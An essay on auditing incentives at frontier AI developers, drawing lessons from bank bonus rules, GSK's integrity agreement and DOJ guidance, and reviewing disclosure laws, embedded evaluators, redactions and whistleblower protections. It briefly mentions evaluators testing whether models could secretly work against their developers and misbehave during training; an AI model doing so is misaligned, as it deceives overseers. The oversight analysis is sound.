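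This second finding matters for AI developers because they rely on staff to judge whether a test result is worrying, and a launch bonus could lead even an honest evaluator to see less danger in that result. The lending experiments are only a rough guide, however, because a loan officer makes hundreds of similar decisions that a bank can later mark as right or wrong, while a developer makes a few large ones.

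Giving executives a bigger stake in the company doesn't seem to have protected banks. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011) studied nearly 100 large US financial firms during the financial crisis. The chief executives held shares and options worth about eight times their annual pay on average, and most kept them as prices collapsed. Firms whose chief executives had interests closer to those of shareholders did no better, and by some measures did worse. The executives may have missed the danger, or taken risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. Either explanation is a reason to doubt that share ownership would make AI executives careful.

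Strong risk managers are a more promising sign. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how powerful and independent the risk function was at 72 US bank holding companies. It covered whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how active and experienced the board's risk committee was, and the risk officer's pay divided by the chief executive's, a simple measure of how much the bank valued the job. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and less risk of extreme losses during it.

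This suggests that an outsider can use the risk officer's standing to help judge how risky a bank is. It doesn't prove that paying risk officers more makes a bank safer, since a cautious board may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous investments.

Anthropic would get an excellent pay ratio of about 1, because its Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, is one of the equally paid co-founders. But the ratio would not reflect the conflict with his other job as chief science officer. A pay ratio for AI developers would be informative only alongside a check for a conflicting second job.

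### Deferral rules, and their retreat

The UK went further than most countries in regulating when bankers receive their bonuses. Its rules once made some senior managers wait up to eight years for the full amount. In October 2025 the Bank of England's regulatory arm and the Financial Conduct Authority halved this to four years and let managers receive some of the money after one year. They had already abolished a cap on bonuses in 2023. The regulators wanted to bring the rules closer to those of other financial centres.

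A shorter wait does not always weaken the incentive. Suppose that a hidden flaw in a banker's work takes four years on average to come to light, and that the bank cancels a deferred bonus of $100 if it learns of the flaw before payday. The expected loss to a banker who hides the flaw, in today's money, is

100 · (1 − e^(−t/4)) / (1 + r)^t

where t is the number of years she must wait and r is the annual rate at which she discounts future money. If r is 5%, the threat costs her $52 with a four-year wait and $59 with an eight-year one. If r is 15%, the figures are $36 and $28, so the longer wait deters her less. In the Indian experiment, delaying the officers' pay by three months already weakened the effect of good incentives. Frontier developers may also employ many people who expect to change jobs or start companies within a few years, so very long deferral might do little to restrain them.

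Rival employers can undo the effect of deferred pay. The Federal Reserve warned about "golden handshakes", in which a new employer compensates a recruit for the deferred pay she gives up by leaving. An AI developer that could cancel a researcher's deferred shares after a safety failure would have little influence over her if a competitor offered to replace them.

The United States still has not finished its own binding rule, more than 16 years after Congress called for one. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010, required six agencies to write joint rules against bonuses that encourage inappropriate risks. They proposed a rule in 2011 and a stricter one in 2016, which would have made the largest institutions defer 60% of senior executives' incentive pay for at least four years. Some of the agencies tried again in 2024, without the Federal Reserve. In the absence of a final rule,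 banks still have the 2010 guidance.

American supervision has also narrowed. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August 2026 two of the three main federal bank regulators finalised standards that limit how far back examiners can look. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the agencies want examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of process and documentation. This may spare banks some pointless paperwork, but it could also make incentive audits harder, since examiners need documents to find a bad bonus plan before it causes losses.

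US exchanges now require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on incorrect accounts. The requirement has covered Anthropic since its listing, but a safety failure would not trigger it. It probably doesn't apply to stock units like the Amodeis' either, because those vest over time rather than on financial results.

Audits have not prevented later failures. Credit Suisse, another of the 25 banks in the 2011 review, lost about $5.5 billion when the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, and needed an emergency rescue by UBS in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank failed that same month. The Federal Reserve's own inquiry found that the bank had tied senior executives' pay to short-term earnings and share returns without measuring risk, and had gone about eight months of 2022 without a chief risk officer. Both problems were easy to see from documents, and examiners were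 already supposed to look for the pay problem under the 2010 guidance. Nobody knows how many other failures the audits prevented, but these cases suggest that supervisors are better at finding bad incentives than at getting banks to change them.

### What carries over to AI developers

Much of the method bank supervisors use to audit incentives requires no data on losses. A board or an outside auditor could apply most of it using an AI developer's existing records.

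| Step | What an auditor could do at an AI developer | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Find the people who can create large risks | List those who approve launches, run large training runs or set testing deadlines, and the teams that matter as a group | AI agents now make some of the decisions |
| Map what triggers their pay | Read launch bonuses, ratings, promotion cases and share grants | Managers may apply pressure that no document records |
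| Test whether pay falls with risk | Compare the pay of managers before and after known incidents and missed tests | No agreed measure of risk, and few serious losses |
| Check the control functions | Find out who sets evaluators' pay and ratings, and what shares they hold | Almost everyone owns shares in the same company |
| Read actual decisions | Sample promotion files, bonus changes and launch minutes | No supervisor can demand them |

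The obstacle in the fourth row is more serious at an AI developer than at a bank. The Federal Reserve accepted that risk managers could share in the whole bank's profits, because a decision about one trade hardly affects those profits. But a decision to delay a launch could move an AI developer's share price.

The guidance recommends that large banks use hypothetical scenarios. These resemble Sharma's idea of modelling a 90-day delay before a launch, but a developer would run them earlier, before adopting a pay plan. The scenarios should cover promotion as well as money. If a delay would cost the project's manager a $300,000 bonus, and the lead evaluator's next promotion depends on that manager's opinion, the plan needs changing.

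The third step is harder because developers have no equivalent of a bank's record of bad loans. But they do have incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI and the faulty training environments at Anthropic. A board could ask whether such an incident affected the rating, promotion or bonus of any manager who had ignored a warning. If none ever did, the company resembles Wells Fargo in 2014.

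Cutting pay after every incident would be a mistake, because employees would stop reporting incidents. Wells Fargo's directors tried to avoid this by treating leaders who had challenged the sales goals in good faith differently from those who had defended them. An AI developer could similarly penalise employees who conceal problems or ignore warnings, and protect the bonuses of those who report problems in their own work.

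The largest difference between supervising banks and auditing AI developers is legal power. Bank examiners can demand records, lower a bank's official rating and order it to change its pay plans. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its controls, and lifted the limit only in 2025. No US authority has comparable powers over pay at an AI developer. The developer's own board has the authority to see the records and change the plans. But Wells Fargo's directors had that authority too, and for years they accepted assurances from the managers they were supposed to oversee.

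## What do drug-company compliance regimes check?

American law lets a drug company promote a medicine only for uses that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved. Doctors may still prescribe it for other uses, which are called off-label. A sales representative whose bonus depends on the number of prescriptions earns as much from an off-label prescription as from an approved one, so she has a reason to encourage both.

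Prosecutors alleged that GlaxoSmithKline promoted the antidepressant Paxil for children and teenagers between 1998 and 2003, although the FDA had never approved it for anyone under 18, and promoted another antidepressant, Wellbutrin, for weight loss and sexual dysfunction. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*, the company agreed in July 2012 to plead guilty to misbranding both drugs and failing to report safety data on Avandia, a diabetes drug. It agreed to pay $1 billion for those crimes and another $2 billion to settle civil claims. The civil claims, which included kickbacks to doctors, remained allegations. The department described pay based on territory sales goals as "one of the driving forces" behind much of the conduct.

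### How an integrity agreement works

A drug company that settles a fraud case often signs a corporate integrity agreement with the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The inspector general can exclude companies from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans. Few large drug companies could afford to lose that revenue, so they accept outside checks, usually for five years. GSK's agreement ran from June 2012 to the end of 2017.

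Under the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* with GSK, the compliance officer had to belong to senior management, report to the board at least quarterly and be free to approach it at any time. The officer could not be the general counsel or chief financial officer, or work under either. A general counsel has to defend the company and may prefer that problems go unrecorded, while a chief financial officer is responsible for results that improper sales would improve.

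Each year, every director had to sign a resolution stating that the board had made "a reasonable inquiry" and believed the compliance programme was effective. Directors who could not agree had to explain why in writing. The heads of the sales and research units signed similar certificates for their own areas. Wells Fargo's directors never had to sign such a statement about sales practices, and might have asked harder questions if they had.

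GSK also had to hire an independent review organisation, such as an accounting or consulting firm. GSK chose the firm, but the inspector general could reject it, repeat its work at GSK's expense, or order GSK to replace it. The firm reviewed GSK's policies at least twice during the agreement, including the bonus plans for sales representatives and their direct managers. It had to find out what determined these employees' pay and how much of it depended on sales of particular products.

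Every year the reviewers also tested samples of what the company had done. For each drug, GSK kept a list of doctors for its representatives to visit, and the reviewers compared 50 names with the company's criteria for that drug. A child psychiatrist on the list for an adult antidepressant would be better evidence of GSK's intentions than its code of conduct.

Some of the other tests were weaker. GSK had to log doctors' questions about its drugs, since a representative could get round the ban on off-label promotion by prompting a doctor to ask. The reviewers sampled 50 questions a year, 40 of which GSK had already investigated for possible off-label promotion. For the other ten, they only had to check that the record was complete. The standard list of things to sample did not include individual bonus payments, which the Federal Reserve's examiners checked at banks, although the inspector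 general could add up to three topics a year.

GSK's own monitors spent whole days with sales representatives, watching their meetings with doctors. After the first period, they had to do this only 25 times a year, and a representative is likely to behave well while being watched. The monitors also read call notes, emails and messages from managers, which were probably better evidence of what happened on an ordinary day.

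Most of the main obligations each carried a fine of $2,500 for every day GSK failed to meet them. GSK was selling about £60 million of products a day in mid-2014, so the fines alone were no deterrent. The inspector general could also exclude the company for a serious breach, but GSK's executives presumably knew that this would be hard to do because it would hurt patients who relied on the company's medicines.

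### GSK changes how it pays people

GSK began changing its sales bonuses before it signed. A spokesman told Compliance Week that the company adopted the change voluntarily in July 2010. From January 2011, its American representatives no longer had individual sales targets. Their bonuses depended instead on selling skills, customers' evaluations and their business unit's results, according to Pharmafile's *GSK changes the way its US sales reps are assessed* (2011).

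The integrity agreement made this binding by barring GSK from rewarding or disciplining representatives or their direct managers for sales volume in their own areas. The ban on discipline mattered because fear of losing a job can push staff harder than a bonus, as it did at Wells Fargo. About ten other drug companies had signed agreements since 2008 that dealt with sales pay, but Pharmaceutical Executive's *Compliance Kulture* notes that GSK's was the first to ban pay based on sales volume entirely.

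GSK also had to be able to recover up to three years of bonuses and share awards from executives involved in significant misconduct, even if they had left the company. The same rule covered executives who knew, or should have known, about repeated misconduct by their subordinates. Members of the top team had to defer a quarter of their annual bonus for three years, and GSK matched the deferred amount. An executive with a $400,000 bonus would defer $100,000 and GSK would add another $100,000, putting $200,000 at stake.

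A committee of GSK's own senior executives decided whether to take the money back, with the board's approval if the case involved a member of the top team. The committee had to report its decisions to the inspector general every year, which gave it a reason to take cases seriously. But outsiders would need to know how often it recovered money, and how much, to judge the programme.

### What happened to sales

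GSK's group sales fell 4% in the second quarter of 2014, largely because of its American business. In GSK's *Q2 2014 analyst webcast transcript* (2014), the company blamed generic competition for one drug and pressure on prices for its respiratory medicines, including its best-seller, Advair. Some analysts privately blamed the new pay system for the slow start of two new lung drugs, according to Fierce Pharma's *Why are Anoro and Breo slow starters?*. Both explanations are plausible, and GSK's sales alone aren't enough to separate them.

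In April 2015 GSK set up a task force to simplify the pay scheme. Fierce Pharma's *With U.S. sales suffering, GSK plots changes to quota-free pay model* reports that American sales staff would automatically get their target bonus for part of the year while the task force worked. GSK did not bring back individual sales targets, but in the United States the agreement, which had more than two years left, did not allow them.

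Senior pay at GSK still followed the company's results. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the 2014 bonus of Andrew Witty, the chief executive who had introduced the new system, fell by 51% as profits slumped. GSK had protected its representatives from sales targets, but its senior executives still had a strong reason to want more sales. An AI developer could create the same mismatch by paying its safety evaluators a flat salary and rewarding the executives above them for launches.

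### The return of sales targets

In May 2019, less than a year and a half after the agreement's term ended, GSK announced that it would bring back individual sales targets for staff who sold specialty medicines, such as cancer drugs. The change began that July in the United States, Britain and Canada, and GSK also raised the maximum bonus for these staff. The company expected about a fifth of its global sales force to move to individual targets if it later extended the change to other countries.

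Representatives who sold vaccines and ordinary prescription medicines kept group targets, but for smaller groups. If everyone in a group normally sells the same amount, a representative who raises her own sales by 10% raises the total by 0.1% in a group of 100 and by 1% in a group of ten. With an individual target, the full 10% counts. Even moving to smaller groups could therefore strengthen the incentive considerably. Variable pay stayed at 25% of the total, so an observer could not detect the difference from the size of the bonus alone.

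GSK said it needed to attract expert sales staff and was still the only company to have made such a broad change. "We had thought that we would be the leader and other companies would follow," GSK executive Sheri Mullen told Fierce Pharma in *GSK may be reviving incentive pay for sales reps*.

| When | What GSK did about individual sales targets | Pressure on the company |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | Ended them in the United States | Federal prosecutors were investigating its marketing |
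| 2012–17 | Kept the American ban | The integrity agreement required it |
| 2013–15 | Extended the ban worldwide | China was investigating it for bribery |
| 2018 to mid-2019 | Kept the ban | The agreement no longer applied |
| July 2019 | Restored them for specialty medicines in three countries | Rivals used individual targets and competed for the same staff |

The American ban between 2012 and 2017 is no evidence of GSK's priorities, because the agreement GSK signed required it. The worldwide ban is better evidence, since the agreement covered only American business. But GSK announced it in December 2013, months after the Chinese investigation became public. The company later dismissed 110 staff in China and paid almost half a billion dollars in fines, according to The Pharma Letter's *With bribery fines behind it, GSK brings back bonuses for sales staff* (2019).

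GSK's decision in 2019 is the most informative because the company was free to choose. In *Changing the Way We Do Business*, GSK had criticised paying representatives by prescriptions and said such practices contributed to a perception that the industry "values profits over patients". In 2019 it brought back a form of sales-based pay where competition for staff was strongest. This suggests that GSK valued separating pay from sales, but not enough to keep losing recruits over it.

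A defender could point out that GSK kept the ban for more than a year after it was no longer required, then only partly lifted it. GSK capped the bonuses, monitored sales data for signs of abuse and withheld variable pay from staff who broke the rules. It also had a new chief executive, Emma Walmsley, so the reversal is weak evidence of what Witty wanted in 2011.

### What prosecutors ask about pay

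The U.S. Justice Department also examines pay and promotion in companies outside health care. Its prosecutors use the department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) when deciding whether to charge a company and what settlement to offer. They consider the compliance programme at the time of both the offence and the charging decision. Comparing the two can show whether a company fixed its incentives or only promised to.

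Since 2020, prosecutors have asked whether a compliance programme is adequately "resourced and empowered", as Mayer Brown's *Quick Compliance Takeaways from DOJ's Recent Guidance Updates* (2020) explains. A revision in 2023 added more questions about pay. The guidance now includes questions like these:

- Can staff meet the company's commercial targets while behaving ethically?
- How much pay has the company cut or cancelled because of misconduct, and has it refused anyone a promotion for the same reason?
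- Has it turned down requests for resources from compliance staff, and on what grounds?
- How do compliance staff compare with other important functions in pay, rank and access to decision-makers?

Asking the third question at OpenAI in 2024 would have revealed why managers refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips.

In March 2023 the department also began a three-year pilot on pay. Every company that settled with its Criminal Division had to include compliance in its pay and bonus system. A company could also reduce its fine by withholding or recovering pay from people involved in the misconduct and from supervisors who knew about it or deliberately ignored it. If it withheld $1 million, it kept the money and paid $1 million less in fines. If it tried in good faith to recover $1 million and failed, it could still get a reduction of up to $250,000.

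By the halfway point, sixteen companies had accepted the pay requirement and three had earned fine reductions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Corporate Enforcement Note*. All three reductions were for pay the companies had withheld, rather than pay recovered from employees. Companies had told the department that recovering pay can cost more than it brings in, especially when an employee sues.

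The companies withheld little pay compared with the size of their settlements. In announcing the settlements, the department said the chemicals company Albemarle had withheld $763,453 and the software company SAP had withheld $109,141. Each company agreed to pay more than $200 million in total.

The department considered the pilot a success, but its evidence was mostly examples. One company had stopped paying its commercial staff for winning contracts and had tied their bonuses to completing ethics training and taking part in an annual integrity review. Removing the old incentive was probably useful, but the new one may mainly reward attendance, the mistake Kerr described at the insurance company. Another company saw more internal reports of possible problems after it began to consider such reporting in annual reviews. Its employees may have become more willing to speak up, so the increase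 could be a good sign.

The evaluation guidance was last updated in September 2024, as far as public sources show. The pilot was due to end in March 2026, and it is unclear whether the department extended it.

### Advice for companies that have not broken the law

Most of an integrity agreement applies only to the company that signed it. In November 2023 the HHS inspector general published general guidance for the health-care industry, including companies that had never settled a case. The guidance is 91 pages long and not binding, according to Law360's *HHS Publishes New Federal Compliance Guidelines* (2023).

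The OIG's General Compliance Program Guidance recommends that the compliance officer report directly to the chief executive or the board, and neither lead nor report to the legal or finance departments. Hall Render's *OIG Issues Highly Anticipated General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023) adds that the officer should have enough standing to deal with other senior leaders as equals. The recommended reporting line is stricter than the one in GSK's agreement, under which the compliance officer reported to a senior vice president who reported to the chief executive. The equivalent at an AI developer would be to keep the head of safety out of the research and product departments, which OpenAI does not do.

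According to Morgan Lewis' *OIG Releases New One Stop Shop General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023), the guidance also explains how to "follow the money" to see whether financial incentives could lead to violations. A company can do this before anyone has been harmed, but without the threat of exclusion, it can also ignore the advice.

### Did marketing change?

Several companies have signed more than one integrity agreement. Pfizer signed them in 2002, 2004, 2009 and 2018. GSK's deal with the Justice Department was its fourth in eight years, according to Pink Sheet's *GSK’s Deal With DoJ Is Fourth In Eight Years* (2011). This record suggests that settlements often fail to change a company's behavior, or that executives treat them as a normal cost of selling drugs.

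Settlements can come years after the violations they cover, which makes the record harder to interpret. According to the government, GSK stopped promoting Paxil for children nine years before it settled the case. A company can therefore reform after one agreement and still sign another over earlier conduct. To judge whether an agreement worked, a researcher should count violations by the year they happened, not the year of the settlement.

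Research on prescriptions gives some reason for doubt. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reported in Health Affairs in 2011 that the government's case over Neurontin, an epilepsy drug, did not deter its off-label use. But doctors may have kept prescribing it out of habit after the company stopped promoting it, so the finding is only indirect evidence about marketing.

As evidence for its pay reform, GSK (2013) reported in its announcement of the worldwide ban that two years of the American scheme had significantly improved customer satisfaction. That doesn't show whether off-label promotion fell. Because rivals kept their individual targets, a researcher could test this by comparing the off-label share of prescriptions for GSK's drugs with the share for similar drugs from other companies, before and after 2011. The partial reversal in 2019 would allow a second test, since GSK restored individual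 targets for some medicines and kept group targets for others.

### What could a reviewer check at an AI developer?

GSK's reviewers had a clear standard for much of their work, because a drug's label lists its approved uses. They could compare the doctors on a sales list with the label without deciding whether the drug was safe. AI developers face few such settled rules. No American regulator has decided how dangerous a model may be at launch, or how long a developer must test it.

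The nearest equivalent to a drug label is the safety framework that a developer publishes under California's SB 53. A reviewer could sample launches and check whether staff finished the promised tests first, and whether anyone lost pay or a promotion for skipping them. But developers write these frameworks themselves and can change them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its requirement to pause. A developer can therefore avoid breaking a commitment by loosening it, which a drug company can't do on its own with a label.

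The inspector general could impose the agreement on GSK only because prosecutors had built a case and the company needed to keep selling to public programmes. No AI developer has been through an equivalent fraud case over the safety of its models. A developer could volunteer for similar checks, but its rivals might not follow, and GSK's experience suggests that the developer would then be under pressure to relax them.

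Waiting for a case would also take too long. GSK signed its agreement 14 years after it allegedly began promoting Paxil for children. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 about eleven weeks apart in 2026. At that rate, it would release more than 60 models in 14 years.

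## What can outsiders find out, and how reliable is it?

GSK's reviewers could read its bonus plans because a settlement with the government required it. No American outsider has a standing right to read a frontier AI developer's bonus plans. Regulators, investors and journalists depend on information disclosed under laws or in lawsuits, on evaluators the developers let in, and on employees who talk. The table starts with the sources that are hardest for a developer to fake.

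| Source | How hard it is to fake | What it can show about priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Court records | Staff wrote most of the documents before any lawsuit, and lying under oath is a crime | Why managers made a decision, if the case depends on it |
| Securities filings | Investors can sue over false statements | Top executives' pay and total research spending |
| Embedded evaluators' reports | Evaluators see internal records, but the developer limits access and publication | Whether safety claims match the internal evidence |
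| Whistleblowers and investigative reporting | Leaked documents are hard to fake, but memories are less reliable | Refused requests, pressure and ignored warnings |
| Safety frameworks required by law | The developer writes them, though false statements can bring fines | Official promises and responsibilities |
| Scorecards | They rely on public material and companies' own answers | A rough comparison of published policies |

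The most reliable sources are sometimes less useful than others. A securities filing is hard to fake, but it won't show whether safety researchers get promoted, which a former employee may know exactly.

### What the law makes developers disclose

The European Union has the rule that comes closest to addressing incentives. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale accidents or misuse. A code of practice published in July 2025 offers one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

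Under the safety chapter's eighth commitment, companies define who is responsible for managing systemic risk, give those people appropriate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. These resources must include staff, money, information and compute, and the company's leadership must oversee how they are allocated. The code sets no minimum amounts. Its examples of a healthy culture include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns.

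The code also describes a division of responsibilities that is presumed adequate, in which the executive who monitors risk management must not also be in charge of research or product development. Jared Kaplan at Anthropic and Mark Chen at OpenAI have both research and safety responsibilities, although either company could give the monitoring role to someone else.

The public sees little of this. Companies send their full frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office but publish summaries only where necessary to deal with systemic risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents and impose fines. It could ask for a bonus plan or a compute log, but it would normally have to keep commercial secrets confidential.

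California's SB 53 requires developers to publish more. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how internal governance ensures that staff follow it, but the law doesn't require developers to disclose safety budgets, bonuses or promotions. They send summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, and reports of serious incidents, only to the state's emergency services office.

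A developer that makes a materially false statement about its compliance can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If its framework promised a share of compute to safety work, as an OpenAI blog post once did, breaking that promise could therefore have legal consequences, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to leave it out.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires a similar framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. It doesn't require them to disclose budgets or pay either. But its oversight office will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and warned them about sales incentives in October 2016, a month after the Wells Fargo settlement. The new office's staff will therefore have colleagues who know how to evaluate bonus plans.

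US securities rules require disclosure of pay, but mostly for top executives. A rule adopted in 2009 extends this to other employees when a company's pay policies create risks that are reasonably likely to materially harm the company. The company makes that judgement itself, and a launch bonus that endangers the public but not the share price would not trigger disclosure. Filings also report research and development spending as a total, with no separate figure for safety.

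| Rule | What the public can read | What only a regulator gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary | Full frameworks and model reports |
| SB 53 | Safety frameworks and launch reports, with some redactions | Summaries of internal-use risks, and incident reports |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety frameworks, with some redactions | Incident reports |
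| US securities rules | Executive pay, total research spending and material risks | Answers to follow-up questions that the company is allowed to keep confidential |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers mostly saw finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

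Anthropic announced an arrangement of this kind on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The arrangement covers six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), METR's staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

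Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR.

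In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
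| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December, and no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |

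Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. In return, Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will get the complete report.

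Critics were most concerned about access to staff. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Assessors can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved, but if one of those employees contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

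Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish what employees tell it in those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This restricts complaints about pressure to launch, which may have no evidence beyond what employees say, much more than technical findings, which Apollo can check by running a test. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can at least report that it declined.

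### What METR published and what Anthropic removed

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's safety claims more than once. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. The report cited a survey of how people used the model, but METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

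In November METR examined Anthropic's next report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Part of the disagreement was about wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR could read, put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, which the company thought was more likely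 too high than too low. But readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to two, and without METR they might never have found out.

METR could not share all the evidence it gained through this access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

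That is a good reason if the evidence describes how to do AI research faster, since publishing it could intensify the race that Anthropic says it wants to slow. But a company could also give that reason to hide something embarrassing. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because outsiders who see only verdicts can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

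Anthropic had removed much less from earlier reviews. In a March review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) counted five redactions and thought that none greatly reduced public understanding. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported no redactions in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although Anthropic could have blocked the whole review. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the November assessment drew on far more private data, so Anthropic had more to protect.

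For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. The two sides may have agreed the terms of that assessment before the October announcement. If Anthropic has the same right over the next report, its October promise will have meant less than it appeared to.

### Does anyone inside look at pay or budgets?

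Under the published terms, no evaluator has the job of examining pay, promotion or safety budgets. OpenAI's four assessors have technical assignments. METR's role at Anthropic is wider, since Dario Amodei wrote in September that embedded evaluators should verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments". That would cover a promise about compute, but probably not a bonus plan unless the company had made a commitment about bonuses.

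Compute is the most likely subject for a future report, because Anthropic has said it wants outsiders to check its figures. Anthropic also cites compute as an example of commercially sensitive information it can't publish in full. As a useful compromise, METR could see the totals and publish only the share used for safety.

Evaluators could also test the limits of their access. For example, if Transluce asked OpenAI for a list of safety teams' compute requests and was refused, it could report the refusal. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the request had nothing to do with the quality of its alignment tests, but it would have more trouble explaining a refusal to an evaluator with a broader assignment.

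### Who pays the evaluators?

An evaluator that needs a developer's money has a reason to judge it leniently. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI pays for the compute. METR relies on donations and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which is enough to keep operating if it loses any one developer's goodwill.

Donations can create a less obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic's founders and many of its staff have pledged shares to charity, and AI safety organisations are obvious candidates for the money. An evaluator that hoped for such gifts would have a financial interest in Anthropic's share price even if it owned no shares. An evaluator's policy on donations from developers' staff therefore matters, as do its contracts.

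Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. One of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, has a large business helping companies adopt Claude. Goodfire has a different connection to the company it assesses. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He reads this as a sign of Goodfire's motives, but also thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work.

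Gyges' main complaint about METR concerns its social ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The field is small, so a skilled evaluator with no friends at any developer may be hard to find. METR's public criticism counts in its favour, because it risked annoying a company that controls its access. But friendships could still affect which questions its staff think to ask, and no published report would reveal that.

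### What whistleblowers can safely reveal

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents when they report dangers. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and update their directors on it every quarter.

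This leaves out many of the people who know about incentives. A payroll manager who notices that launch teams get triple bonuses does not assess catastrophic risk, so she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law covers reports of illegal conduct, but paying such bonuses is legal, and so is refusing a safety team's request for chips. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside research groups. It would not have covered the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 if, as the company alleged, they shared information with an AI safety organisation.

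European law is broader in one respect. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. In the United States, employees can also report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays successful informants 10% to 30% of large penalties. Now that Anthropic is listed, an employee who knew it had lied to investors about safety spending could report it to the SEC and would have a financial reason to do so.

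The most useful protection for sharing pay information is an ordinary California employment law that forbids employers to stop workers from disclosing their own wages. Safety and capability researchers could therefore lawfully compare their salaries and publish the results by grade. The list would be skewed if people who felt underpaid were the most eager to contribute, and shares would be hard to value, but it would still be better evidence than the pay ranges in job advertisements.

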